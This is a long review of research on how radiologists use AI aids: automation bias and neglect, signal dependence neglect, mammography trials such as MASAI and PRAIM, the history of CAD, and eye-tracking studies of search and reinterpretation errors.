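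The researchers define automation neglect as *b* below *d*, meaning that the reader gives the AI less weight than their own opinion. Automation bias is the reverse. They prove that a reader whose only error is automation neglect, with *d* equal to 1, never does worse on average after seeing the output. Such a reader adjusts their opinion in the right direction, but by too little. Automation neglect alone therefore cannot explain why uncertain output made radiologists worse, so the researchers looked for a second error.

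The researchers propose that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist becomes suspicious of a hazy patch, and the AI then gives a high probability because of the same patch. Much of the AI's output repeats evidence the radiologist has already used, so a radiologist who treats it as a fresh opinion counts the patch twice. The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect.

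An invented example shows how the two errors interact. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 8 on its own, but only 2 after allowing for the evidence the radiologist has already seen. The correct final odds are 1/4 × 2, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. The table compares this with other ways of using the output. The radiologist's own odds always get full weight (*d* = 1). "Half weight" means *b* = 0.5, which is the same as taking the square root of the likelihood ratio.

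| Use of the AI output | Own odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 20% |
| Allows for shared evidence, half weight | 1.4 | 26% |
| Allows for shared evidence, full weight (correct) | 2 | 33% |
| Treats it as independent, half weight | 2.8 | 41% |
| Treats it as independent, full weight | 8 | 67% |

The radiologist who reaches 41% gave the AI too little weight but still raised the probability too far, because giving half weight to the exaggerated likelihood ratio raises it more than giving full weight to the correct one. If the radiologist orders follow-up whenever the probability is above 35%, this patient would get it, although neither the unaided estimate nor the correct one exceeds that threshold.

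The researchers estimated the real weights from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI. They took the radiologist's own odds from the unaided answer, and the likelihood ratios from a machine-learning model they trained on the panel's verdicts. They then looked for the values of *b* and *d* that best predicted the aided answers, using other radiologists' readings of each case to correct for random variation in the radiologist's own.

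The version of the formula in which readers ignore shared evidence fitted the data far better than two versions in which they allow for it. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. With these weights, a likelihood ratio of 8 has the effect of a ratio of 1.7. The radiologist in the example would end up at 34%, which is almost exactly right because the two errors happen to cancel.

Radiologists who treat the AI's score as independent of what they see on the X-ray can raise their estimates when they should lower them. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and that it is present in 30% of those to whom the AI gives a middling score. Considered alone, the score is evidence for the finding because it doubles the probability. But a radiologist who has seen convincing signs on the X-ray should expect the AI to be fairly sure too, so a middling score may be a reason to lower the estimate.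 In one experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's output was between 20% and 60%, although the researchers' calculations implied that they should have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the unaided readings by what a reader who ignores shared evidence would do after seeing the AI's output. The table shows how much the average gap between the radiologists' readings and the panel's verdict changed after the radiologists saw that output, and how much it would have changed for an ideal reader who combined the information correctly. Negative numbers are improvements.

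| A reader who ignores shared evidence would... | Share of readings | Observed change | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| move the right way, and no further than justified | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| move the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| move the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The ideal reader would have narrowed the gap by nearly 8 points, about a third, though some of that gain would probably come from correcting the radiologists' miscalibrated estimates rather than from the AI.

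These results conflict less with those of the City group than the terms "automation neglect" and "automation bias" suggest. Agarwal and colleagues would say that the radiologist who reaches 41% shows automation neglect, since *b* is below *d*. The same radiologist shows automation bias in the more usual sense of the term, because the output moved the estimate too far. Readers can discount an aid in general and still make errors in particular cases by following it.

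### Dividing cases between AI and radiologist

If radiologists cannot combine AI output with their own judgement, one solution is not to require it. Agarwal and colleagues examine a system in which the AI processes every X-ray first. Depending on the AI's output, the system accepts its answer, sends the case to a radiologist who does not see the output, or sends it to one who does.

The best rule depends on how bad a missed finding is compared with the cost of a radiologist's time, which the researchers set at $10 per patient. They inferred from the follow-up recommendations that the median radiologist weighted a false positive half as heavily as a miss. They did not know the dollar cost of a miss, so they tried a wide range of values.

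For airspace opacity, the rule leaves nearly every case to the AI if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, the rule assigns radiologists more cases, up to 51%, most of which they should read without seeing the AI's output. The version of the rule with the fewest errors would still save $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read everything. If radiologists combined the AI's output with their own information correctly, aided reading would be the best choice for far more cases, so the argument for having radiologists and the AI work separately depends on these errors being hard to fix.

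Rajpurkar made a broader proposal in a 2025 editorial with Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements. The AI could work first, for example by summarising the patient's records before the radiologist reads the images. The radiologist could work first and then have the AI draft the report. Or a clinic could allocate cases, with the AI clearing normal screening examinations and passing abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers case allocation the most promising.

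The editorial argues for trying these arrangements but does not test them. It calls for clinics to run pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and predicts that many places will mix the three arrangements. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

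### Objections to the experiment and the remedy

The claim that the AI beat most radiologists depends heavily on the panel used as the standard. The panel's verdicts are expert opinions, and for about 30% of the main findings the average opinion was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average judgement of the other participants as the standard, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. By this standard, the AI's output also made the aided readers worse on average, by 0.8 or 1.9 points depending on whether the participants who set the standard had seen the clinical history.

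That alternative is also flawed, because participants may share mistakes that the panel would avoid. The researchers reply that the consensus of several highly experienced specialists is a sensible target for patient care, and that many chest findings have no definitive test. Where such tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill. Still, a panel cannot reveal a lesion that all its members missed, whereas de Hoop and colleagues could check radiographs against CT scans and tissue samples. When the researchers tried other standards, they still found that uncertain output harmed readers' performance, but the AI's superiority, which would justify letting it decide cases alone, did not hold up.

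The estimate of automation neglect is also fragile because it treats the radiologists' stated probabilities as accurate. These averaged 23%, but the panel judged only about 15% of the findings to be present. Agarwal and colleagues checked the estimate by replacing each unaided probability with the frequency at which findings were present when radiologists gave such an answer. The weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the reader's own opinion fell to 0.64, so by this measure radiologists barely favoured themselves over the AI. The version of the model in which readers ignore shared evidence still fitted best, so that error is better supported than automation neglect.

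Readers may have erred simply because they took the AI's output at face value. In the first design, that output averaged 31%, about twice the rate at which the panel identified the two main findings. The participants' instructions described the output as probabilities, so a radiologist who believed them could reason well and still raise too many estimates. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether readers reason badly or misunderstand how the AI behaves, but the remedy depends on the answer. If readers misunderstand the AI, better calibrated scores might solve part of the problem without taking any cases away from radiologists.

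The AI was also old, a version of the 2019 academic model CheXpert that analysed images shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels and used no clinical history. A better model could safely decide more cases alone, which would strengthen the argument for dividing cases between AI and readers. It might also help readers more, as the better model did in the Seoul experiment by Lee and colleagues. The lack of an average gain in one experiment with one model is weak evidence of what current aids would do.

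Dividing cases would be harder in a clinic than in the calculation, which considers one finding at a time. An AI might give a confident prediction that a patient's lungs are clear but an uncertain one about the heart. A radiologist then has to open the X-ray anyway, and much of the saving is lost. Hiding the output may not fully work either, because radiologists who know they receive only the cases with uncertain predictions have learned something about the output and may read those cases differently. The researchers leave this possibility to future work.

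Finally, the participants had little time to become familiar with the AI. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before, but the introduction to this one consisted of instructions, a video and 50 example images. Radiologists who use an aid every day may treat it differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced an aid for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans.

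In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the aid flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the aid was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that their data fit both explanations. When the aid found no clot, the radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout, so any reluctance to accept its output was about positive results. Even after five years of use, some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

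## The view that aided reading works in clinical practice

Some researchers give more weight to results from clinics than to errors in experiments. They reason that an aid may occasionally mislead a radiologist but still does more good than harm if radiologists find more cancers with it and no more cancers turn up later in women whose mammograms they judged normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) use such results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* to support their call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines.

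The history of CAD is a reason for caution. CAD also did well in early tests, and most American clinics had adopted it by the time large studies failed to find a benefit.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, only mammograms with the highest score had two readers. The detection rates from Conti given earlier came from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The table shows the later results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

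| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (interim analysis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-positive recalls (interim analysis) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less screen reading to do in the AI group.

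The interval cancers matter most for judging bias. If a low score or a missing mark reassures a radiologist who would otherwise have recalled a woman, her cancer may be diagnosed before her next screening. The researchers decided in advance to call the AI non-inferior if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

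The increase in cancers found at screening was much larger than the drop in interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table correspond to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some would probably have turned up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have harmed the woman, which is known as overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

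The interval cancers in the AI group looked somewhat less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in that group and 89 in the other. The number that had reached at least the second of four tumour-size stages was 38 in the AI group and 48 in the other. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

### Screening in Germany and the United States

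PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, whether or not they used AI. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use viewing software that showed the AI's output. The examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them did.

The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. When a radiologist judged one of these most suspicious examinations normal, the software displayed an alert, showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

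After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

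Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower than the control group's. The researchers had to change their analysis plan because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. They weighted the data to compare similar examinations read by similar pairs of radiologists. They also ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This makes the result more credible, but PRAIM remains weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

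More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Radiologists found 1.4 of these cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 0.8 when they did not. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, McCabe and colleagues compared the effect of an AI workflow on 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists in the United States. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, the generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before their clinics introduced the workflow and 4.99 afterwards. Specialists using the same workflow found 4.76, and their detection rate did not change significantly.

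The generalists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose slightly, from 3.38% to 3.89%.

The generalists' gain with AI may have come partly from second readers. Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, a press release from the AI's maker, explains that the workflow included a "Safeguard Review". If the AI flagged an examination as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, the software sent the images to another expert. Hall notes that radiologists who knew about this review may have changed how often they recalled women, and that the researchers had no data on interval cancers.

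The study also compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the results. An earlier abstract from DeepHealth, the software's maker, appears to describe the same data. In that abstract, the first period ran from September 2021 to May 2022, when radiologists used older CAD, and the second from August to December 2022.

### Trials with chest radiographs

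Randomised trials of AI on chest radiographs have had mixed results. Nam and colleagues (2023) assigned 10,476 people at a Korean health-screening centre to have their radiographs read with or without AI. Radiologists detected lung nodules large enough to need action in 31 people (0.59%) with AI and 13 (0.25%) without it, and the share of false referrals did not differ significantly. Because these numbers are small, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial also gives little evidence about false reassurance, because a detection rate does not include nodules that everybody missed.

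Hwang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar trial among about 3,600 emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. Sensitivity was about 67% with AI and 66% without it, and false-positive rates were also similar. An aid that helps radiologists find rare nodules in mostly healthy people may add little when patients are ill and the radiologist already expects to find something.

### The record of CAD

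CAD's early results also looked encouraging. In the 2003 reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier screening mammograms, all passed as normal at the time. Thirty-one of the women later developed interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, while their recall rate among women without cancer rose from 17% to 24%.

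American regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) report in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that Medicare paid about $7 extra per image and private insurers paid more than $20, while a second radiologist's reading earned nothing extra. By 2008, clinics used CAD for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

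Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the results in 2007. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three American states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during this period, so the researchers could compare their readings before and after the change, and with those of facilities that never had it. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, a fall of three percentage points in specificity would mean recalling almost 300 more healthy women.

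Defenders of CAD could reply that the radiologists were new to it and that the facilities used film mammograms, but a second study addressed both points. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities. All the screenings took place after 2003, and the researchers told HealthDay (2015) that radiologists should have known how to use the software by then.

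Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Only the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ was higher with CAD, and this was also the clearest increase in PRAIM.

Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. With CAD, their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high (odds ratio 0.53). At that ratio, a radiologist who would detect 87% of cancers without CAD would detect about 78% with it. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very small, and the researchers did not choose at random which mammograms had CAD. Fenton argued in a commentary on the study that Medicare should stop paying for CAD. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* summarises the commentary.

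British results were more favourable. In the CADET II trial, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Double reading detected 199 of 227 cancers with a recall rate of 3.4%, and single reading with CAD detected 198 with a recall rate of 3.9%.

CADET II does not contradict the American studies, because it made a different comparison. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so Fenton and Lehman compared a single reader with CAD to a single reader without it. CADET II had no group with a single unaided reader, so it cannot show how many cancers CAD added. Masud and colleagues describe a cost study that estimated single reading with CAD would cost £227 to £590 more per 1,000 women than double reading, depending on the size of the screening unit.

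### Why CAD disappointed

One explanation is that CAD placed too many false marks. In the 2003 reader study, it marked 82% of the mammograms of women without cancer. Radiologists who take such marks seriously recall more healthy women, as they did in Fenton's study, while those who learn to ignore them also miss the few marks that would have helped. Specificity with CAD was normal in Lehman's study, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore the marks by then.

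Others blame the way people used CAD, since nothing forced radiologists to read the images unaided first or to disregard missing marks. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that CAD "did not fail in isolation", and that doctors also did a poor job of evaluating it, deploying it and reading alongside it. Radiologists in Lehman's study detected fewer cancers with CAD than without it. False marks alone do not easily explain this, but reassurance from missing marks or less careful searching would.

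The two explanations lead to different expectations of AI. If false marks were the main problem, more accurate software should solve it, and PRAIM gives some support for this. About one in 11 of its safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas Nishikawa estimated that CAD produced at most one useful mark for about every 2,000 false ones. Radiologists accepted almost half of the PRAIM alerts. If careless use was the main problem, however, more accurate software could make it worse by giving radiologists more reason to trust the software.

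The trials cannot fully settle this, because current aids differ from CAD in more than accuracy. PRAIM's safety net displayed a location only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, and only for the most suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues say this design limits automation bias, and it may explain some of the benefit attributed to the software.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

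Experiments greatly overstate how many errors an aid will cause in practice, because their test sets contain so many cases in which the aid is wrong. Suppose that, in both settings, false reassurance causes a reader to overlook a quarter of the cancers that the aid misses. This would add five missed cancers among the 60 cases in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiments, but only one or two among the 10,000 women in the earlier screening example.

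That tendency may also differ between the laboratory and the clinic. Readers in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, and an unusually high number of cancers can shift their threshold for recall. They may also notice that the aid is often wrong and trust it less. The experiment would then overstate the number of errors but understate how readily readers follow an aid they trust.

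An aid that is almost always right gives radiologists little practice in catching its mistakes. Radiologists in PRAIM found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 2,800 with that tag, and these would include only about one detected cancer every two years. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation describes experiments in which people overlooked more failures when a machine had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. It is uncertain whether this happens to radiologists in screening, but they have more reason to stop checking an accurate aid the longer they use it.

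PRAIM provides a rough test because the AI processed every examination, including those in the control group. The table shows what happened to the examinations the AI tagged as normal, with unadjusted rates calculated from the raw counts.

| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
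| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found just over half as many cancers per 1,000 of these examinations, as one would expect if the tag had reassured them. But they recalled slightly more of the women, which does not fit that explanation. The comparison is also weak because there were few cancers and the radiologists chose which software to use. In addition, often only one of the two readers in the AI group used the AI viewer, and some radiologists saw the tag in their case list before reading the examination in the other software.

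Eisemann and colleagues accept that a normal tag "may exploit automation bias", but say this could be beneficial because radiologists may recall fewer healthy women. The absence of a mark created the same trade-off with CAD, but CAD missed far more cancers.

### How a net benefit can hide lost cancers

A trial can find that radiologists detect more cancers with an aid even if the aid causes them to miss some. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the aid fails to flag, *g* the rise in readers' sensitivity for the cancers it flags, and *l* the fall in their sensitivity for the others. Then:

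change in overall sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, gives a large value of *l*. Readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If an aid fails to flag 10% of cancers and has this effect in the clinic, readers will miss about three more cancers in every 100, but a rise of only 3.6 percentage points in their sensitivity for the flagged cancers will offset that loss.

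In the example with 60 cancers, suppose that *g* is 10 points. Readers would find about five more of the 54 flagged cancers and about two fewer of the six unflagged ones. A trial would correctly show that readers found three or four more cancers overall. But the women who lost out would be different from those who benefited, and the programme could have done even better by keeping the gain without the loss.

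The loss shrinks as aids improve. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study in which the examinations an AI rated as lower risk contained only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. With that value of *m*, a fall from 71% to 39% would mean that readers miss less than one additional cancer in 100. The true share of cancers the AI misses is probably higher, because the 2.7% leaves out interval cancers.

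So the laboratory findings and the trial results can both be right. Someone deciding whether to introduce an aid mainly needs the overall result, while someone designing or using one also needs to know *l*.

### Why MASAI cannot isolate the bias

MASAI measured the combined effect of several changes. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the radiologists also saw the AI's output. Suppose a woman in the AI group had a score of 4 and her single reader missed her cancer. The low score may have reassured the reader, or the reader may have missed the cancer anyway and a second radiologist would have caught it. Similarly, if a cancer with a score of 10 was found, the reason may be that the radiologists knew the risk was high or that there were two of them.

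Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows that AI can help without influencing a radiologist's first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent reader whose results the radiologists did not see when they read the mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Some of the benefit in MASAI may likewise have come from sending the right cases to a second reader, rather than from any effect of the AI's output on the first reader's judgement.

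To isolate the bias, researchers would need to run the AI on every examination, keep the number of readers the same, and decide at random whether the readers see the output. They would then follow the women for at least two years to identify the cancers the AI missed, and compare how many of those the readers caught with and without the output. PRAIM came close to this design, but it let the radiologists choose whether to see the output.

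Such a trial would have to be large. If false reassurance reduced sensitivity for cancers the aid missed from 71% to 39%, researchers would need about 34 of these cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With six such cancers per 10,000 women, they would need about 57,000 women in each group, slightly more than in each group of MASAI. If sensitivity fell by only 10 percentage points, they would need about 580,000 in each group, and more still if the aid missed fewer cancers.

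A cheaper method is to have radiologists record an opinion before and after they see the output. Researchers could then count the women whom a radiologist wanted to recall at first but not after seeing the output, and check which of them later developed cancer. This would reveal cases in which the output led a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion, but not whether radiologists search less carefully from the start because they know the output is coming.

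## Whether readers search less or reinterpret what they see

When a reader misses a cancer that the aid also missed, there are two likely explanations. The reader may have stopped searching sooner than usual because the aid marked nothing, or marked a harmless spot elsewhere, and so never looked at the cancer properly. Stopping early mostly produces what Kundel calls search errors. Or the reader may have seen the cancer and found it suspicious, but decided it was normal tissue after noticing that the aid had not marked it, which Kundel calls a decision error.

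Reduced searching and reinterpretation need different remedies. To keep radiologists from searching less, a clinic can make them finish looking before any output appears. This doesn't help a radiologist who finds a cancer but dismisses it after seeing the output. It could make that error more likely, because the output becomes the last thing the radiologist sees before deciding. Such a radiologist needs to know how often the aid misses cancers of this kind. A clinic could also have a colleague check any suspicion that a radiologist drops after seeing the output.

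### Fewer fixations and many more misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The AI, a commercial product, marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's output was wrong in 28 of them, with 14 missed cancers and 14 normal cases that it had marked. The rest were 26 correctly marked cancers and six normal cases with correct output.

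When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. The readers also looked around slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. On the normal cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, and fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

Press reports have misreported the fixation lengths. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives them as 54 and 56 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes them to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the normal cases with false marks.

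Taib and colleagues believe that readers missed these cancers because they searched less. Hall quotes them describing "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Pesapane also uses the eye-tracking data to explain the drop in sensitivity.

The change in gaze looks too small to explain the drop in sensitivity. Readers spent about 25 seconds on a case with no marks, and over that time the difference amounts to less than one fixation. If sensitivity had fallen in proportion to the fixations, it would have gone from 71% to about 66%. Either something else accounts for most of the loss, or the missing fixations were unusually important. They may have been, because a second look at a faint shadow can decide whether a radiologist reports it, even though one look barely changes an average over the whole reading.

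The measure is hard to interpret. Eyes normally fixate several times a second, so a rate below one every two seconds suggests that the researchers counted only some fixations, perhaps the longer ones or those in certain areas. A rate for the whole case also doesn't show whether the reader looked at the cancer. Fewer fixations could also be a result of reinterpretation, because a radiologist who sees a suspicious area, notices that it has no mark and decides that it is normal has no reason to look at it again.

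Another problem is that everyone read without AI first, so any change between the two rounds could look like an effect of the AI. Six weeks is long enough to forget most mammograms, but readers who had already taken the test once may have searched the images less the second time, or become more reluctant to recall women. Greater reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, the pattern Taib and colleagues found in the cases where the AI was wrong.

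Taib and colleagues can partly answer the objection that reading order caused the change in gaze. According to Hall, they found that gaze changed only in cases with wrong output, whereas an effect of order should appear in all cases. This argument would be stronger if the test had included more than six normal cases with correct output. In the correctly marked cancers, the marks may have drawn readers' eyes and hidden a general decline in how much they looked. Having half the readers start with AI would have removed most of this doubt.

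The higher specificity is a clue that readers were reinterpreting what they saw. The normal cases were difficult, since the typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 without AI. In one example in AuntMinnie, the AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The marks were false, but their low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about the same areas.

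### Looking at less of the image

By 2012, researchers had linked computer marks to narrower searches. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, asked 47 people without radiology training to find a target hidden in a noisy pattern. Some had a simulated aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, people with the aid looked at less of the display than people without it and missed more of the unmarked targets. In the second, where the aid helped people identify items rather than locate them, those with the aid again looked at less of the display but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

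A later study found the same narrowing in radiologists, along with better accuracy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. Half of the examinations were from women with breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%. They looked longer at the lesions, and their area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87% and specificity from 89% to 91%, but neither change was statistically significant.

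The radiologists in this study could choose when to switch the marks on. According to *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*, they covered more of the breast before switching them on than afterwards, so many of them seem to have done much of their own search first. With AI, they spent less time on examinations it rated low risk and more on those it rated medium-high. Gommers suggested in RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists.

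Whether such reassurance is dangerous depends on how many cancers the AI misses, and here it seems to have missed very few. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an editorial on the study in which Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI. With a low enough threshold, it would have flagged every cancer and still cleared half of the normal examinations. Radiologists who skipped the areas this AI did not flag therefore risked missing few cancers. The study shows that radiologists search less of the breast with an accurate aid, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid is wrong.

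Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers by how the radiologists had looked at them. There were 165 misses in 900 unaided readings and 115 in 900 readings with AI. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus* reports that the rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ significantly with and without AI. If the narrower search had caused many cancers to go unseen, search errors should have become more common.

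Marks do not always narrow the search. In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs with simulated box marks, and again without them at least two weeks later. The table compares the pilot's results, which cover only correctly marked lesions, with those of Gommers and colleagues.

| Change when readers had the aid | Gommers and colleagues (mammograms) | *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (chest radiographs) |
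|---|---|---|
| Time before first looking at the lesion | No clear change | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 1.0 second longer | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | 1.6 points lower | 10.5 points higher |
| Reading time | No clear change | 4.9 seconds longer |

CAD had a similar effect in a British study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD led readers to look at polyps sooner but take longer over the scans.

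The order of the readings may explain part of the difference. The radiologists in the chest study always read with boxes first, and the readers in Taib and colleagues' study always read with AI second. In both studies people looked around more the first time, which would be expected if they grew quicker with practice. But practice cannot explain why the chest radiologists found lesions sooner with the boxes, because it should have made them quicker in the second session, when there were no boxes.

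One of the three chest radiologists depended heavily on the boxes. On the 12 radiographs that had a lesion but no box, this reader got eight right without the aid and two in the session with boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. The dependent reader also called ten of 12 normal radiographs abnormal when they had a false box, compared with five without. A shorter search could explain the missed lesions but not the false alarms, so this reader seems to have relied on the boxes to decide whether a lesion was present. The gaze data support this interpretation only weakly, because the researchers analysed them only for correctly marked lesions.

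### Readers who find a lesion and change their minds

The clearest evidence of reinterpretation comes from experiments in which readers answer before they see any output. In the Seoul experiment, for example, a radiologist who had found a 3 cm cancer and diagnosed it correctly gave up that diagnosis after seeing the output. Such cases show that reinterpretation happens, but not that it is the usual cause of misses. These experiments are especially likely to produce reinterpretation, because readers who have already answered can do little with the output except reconsider.

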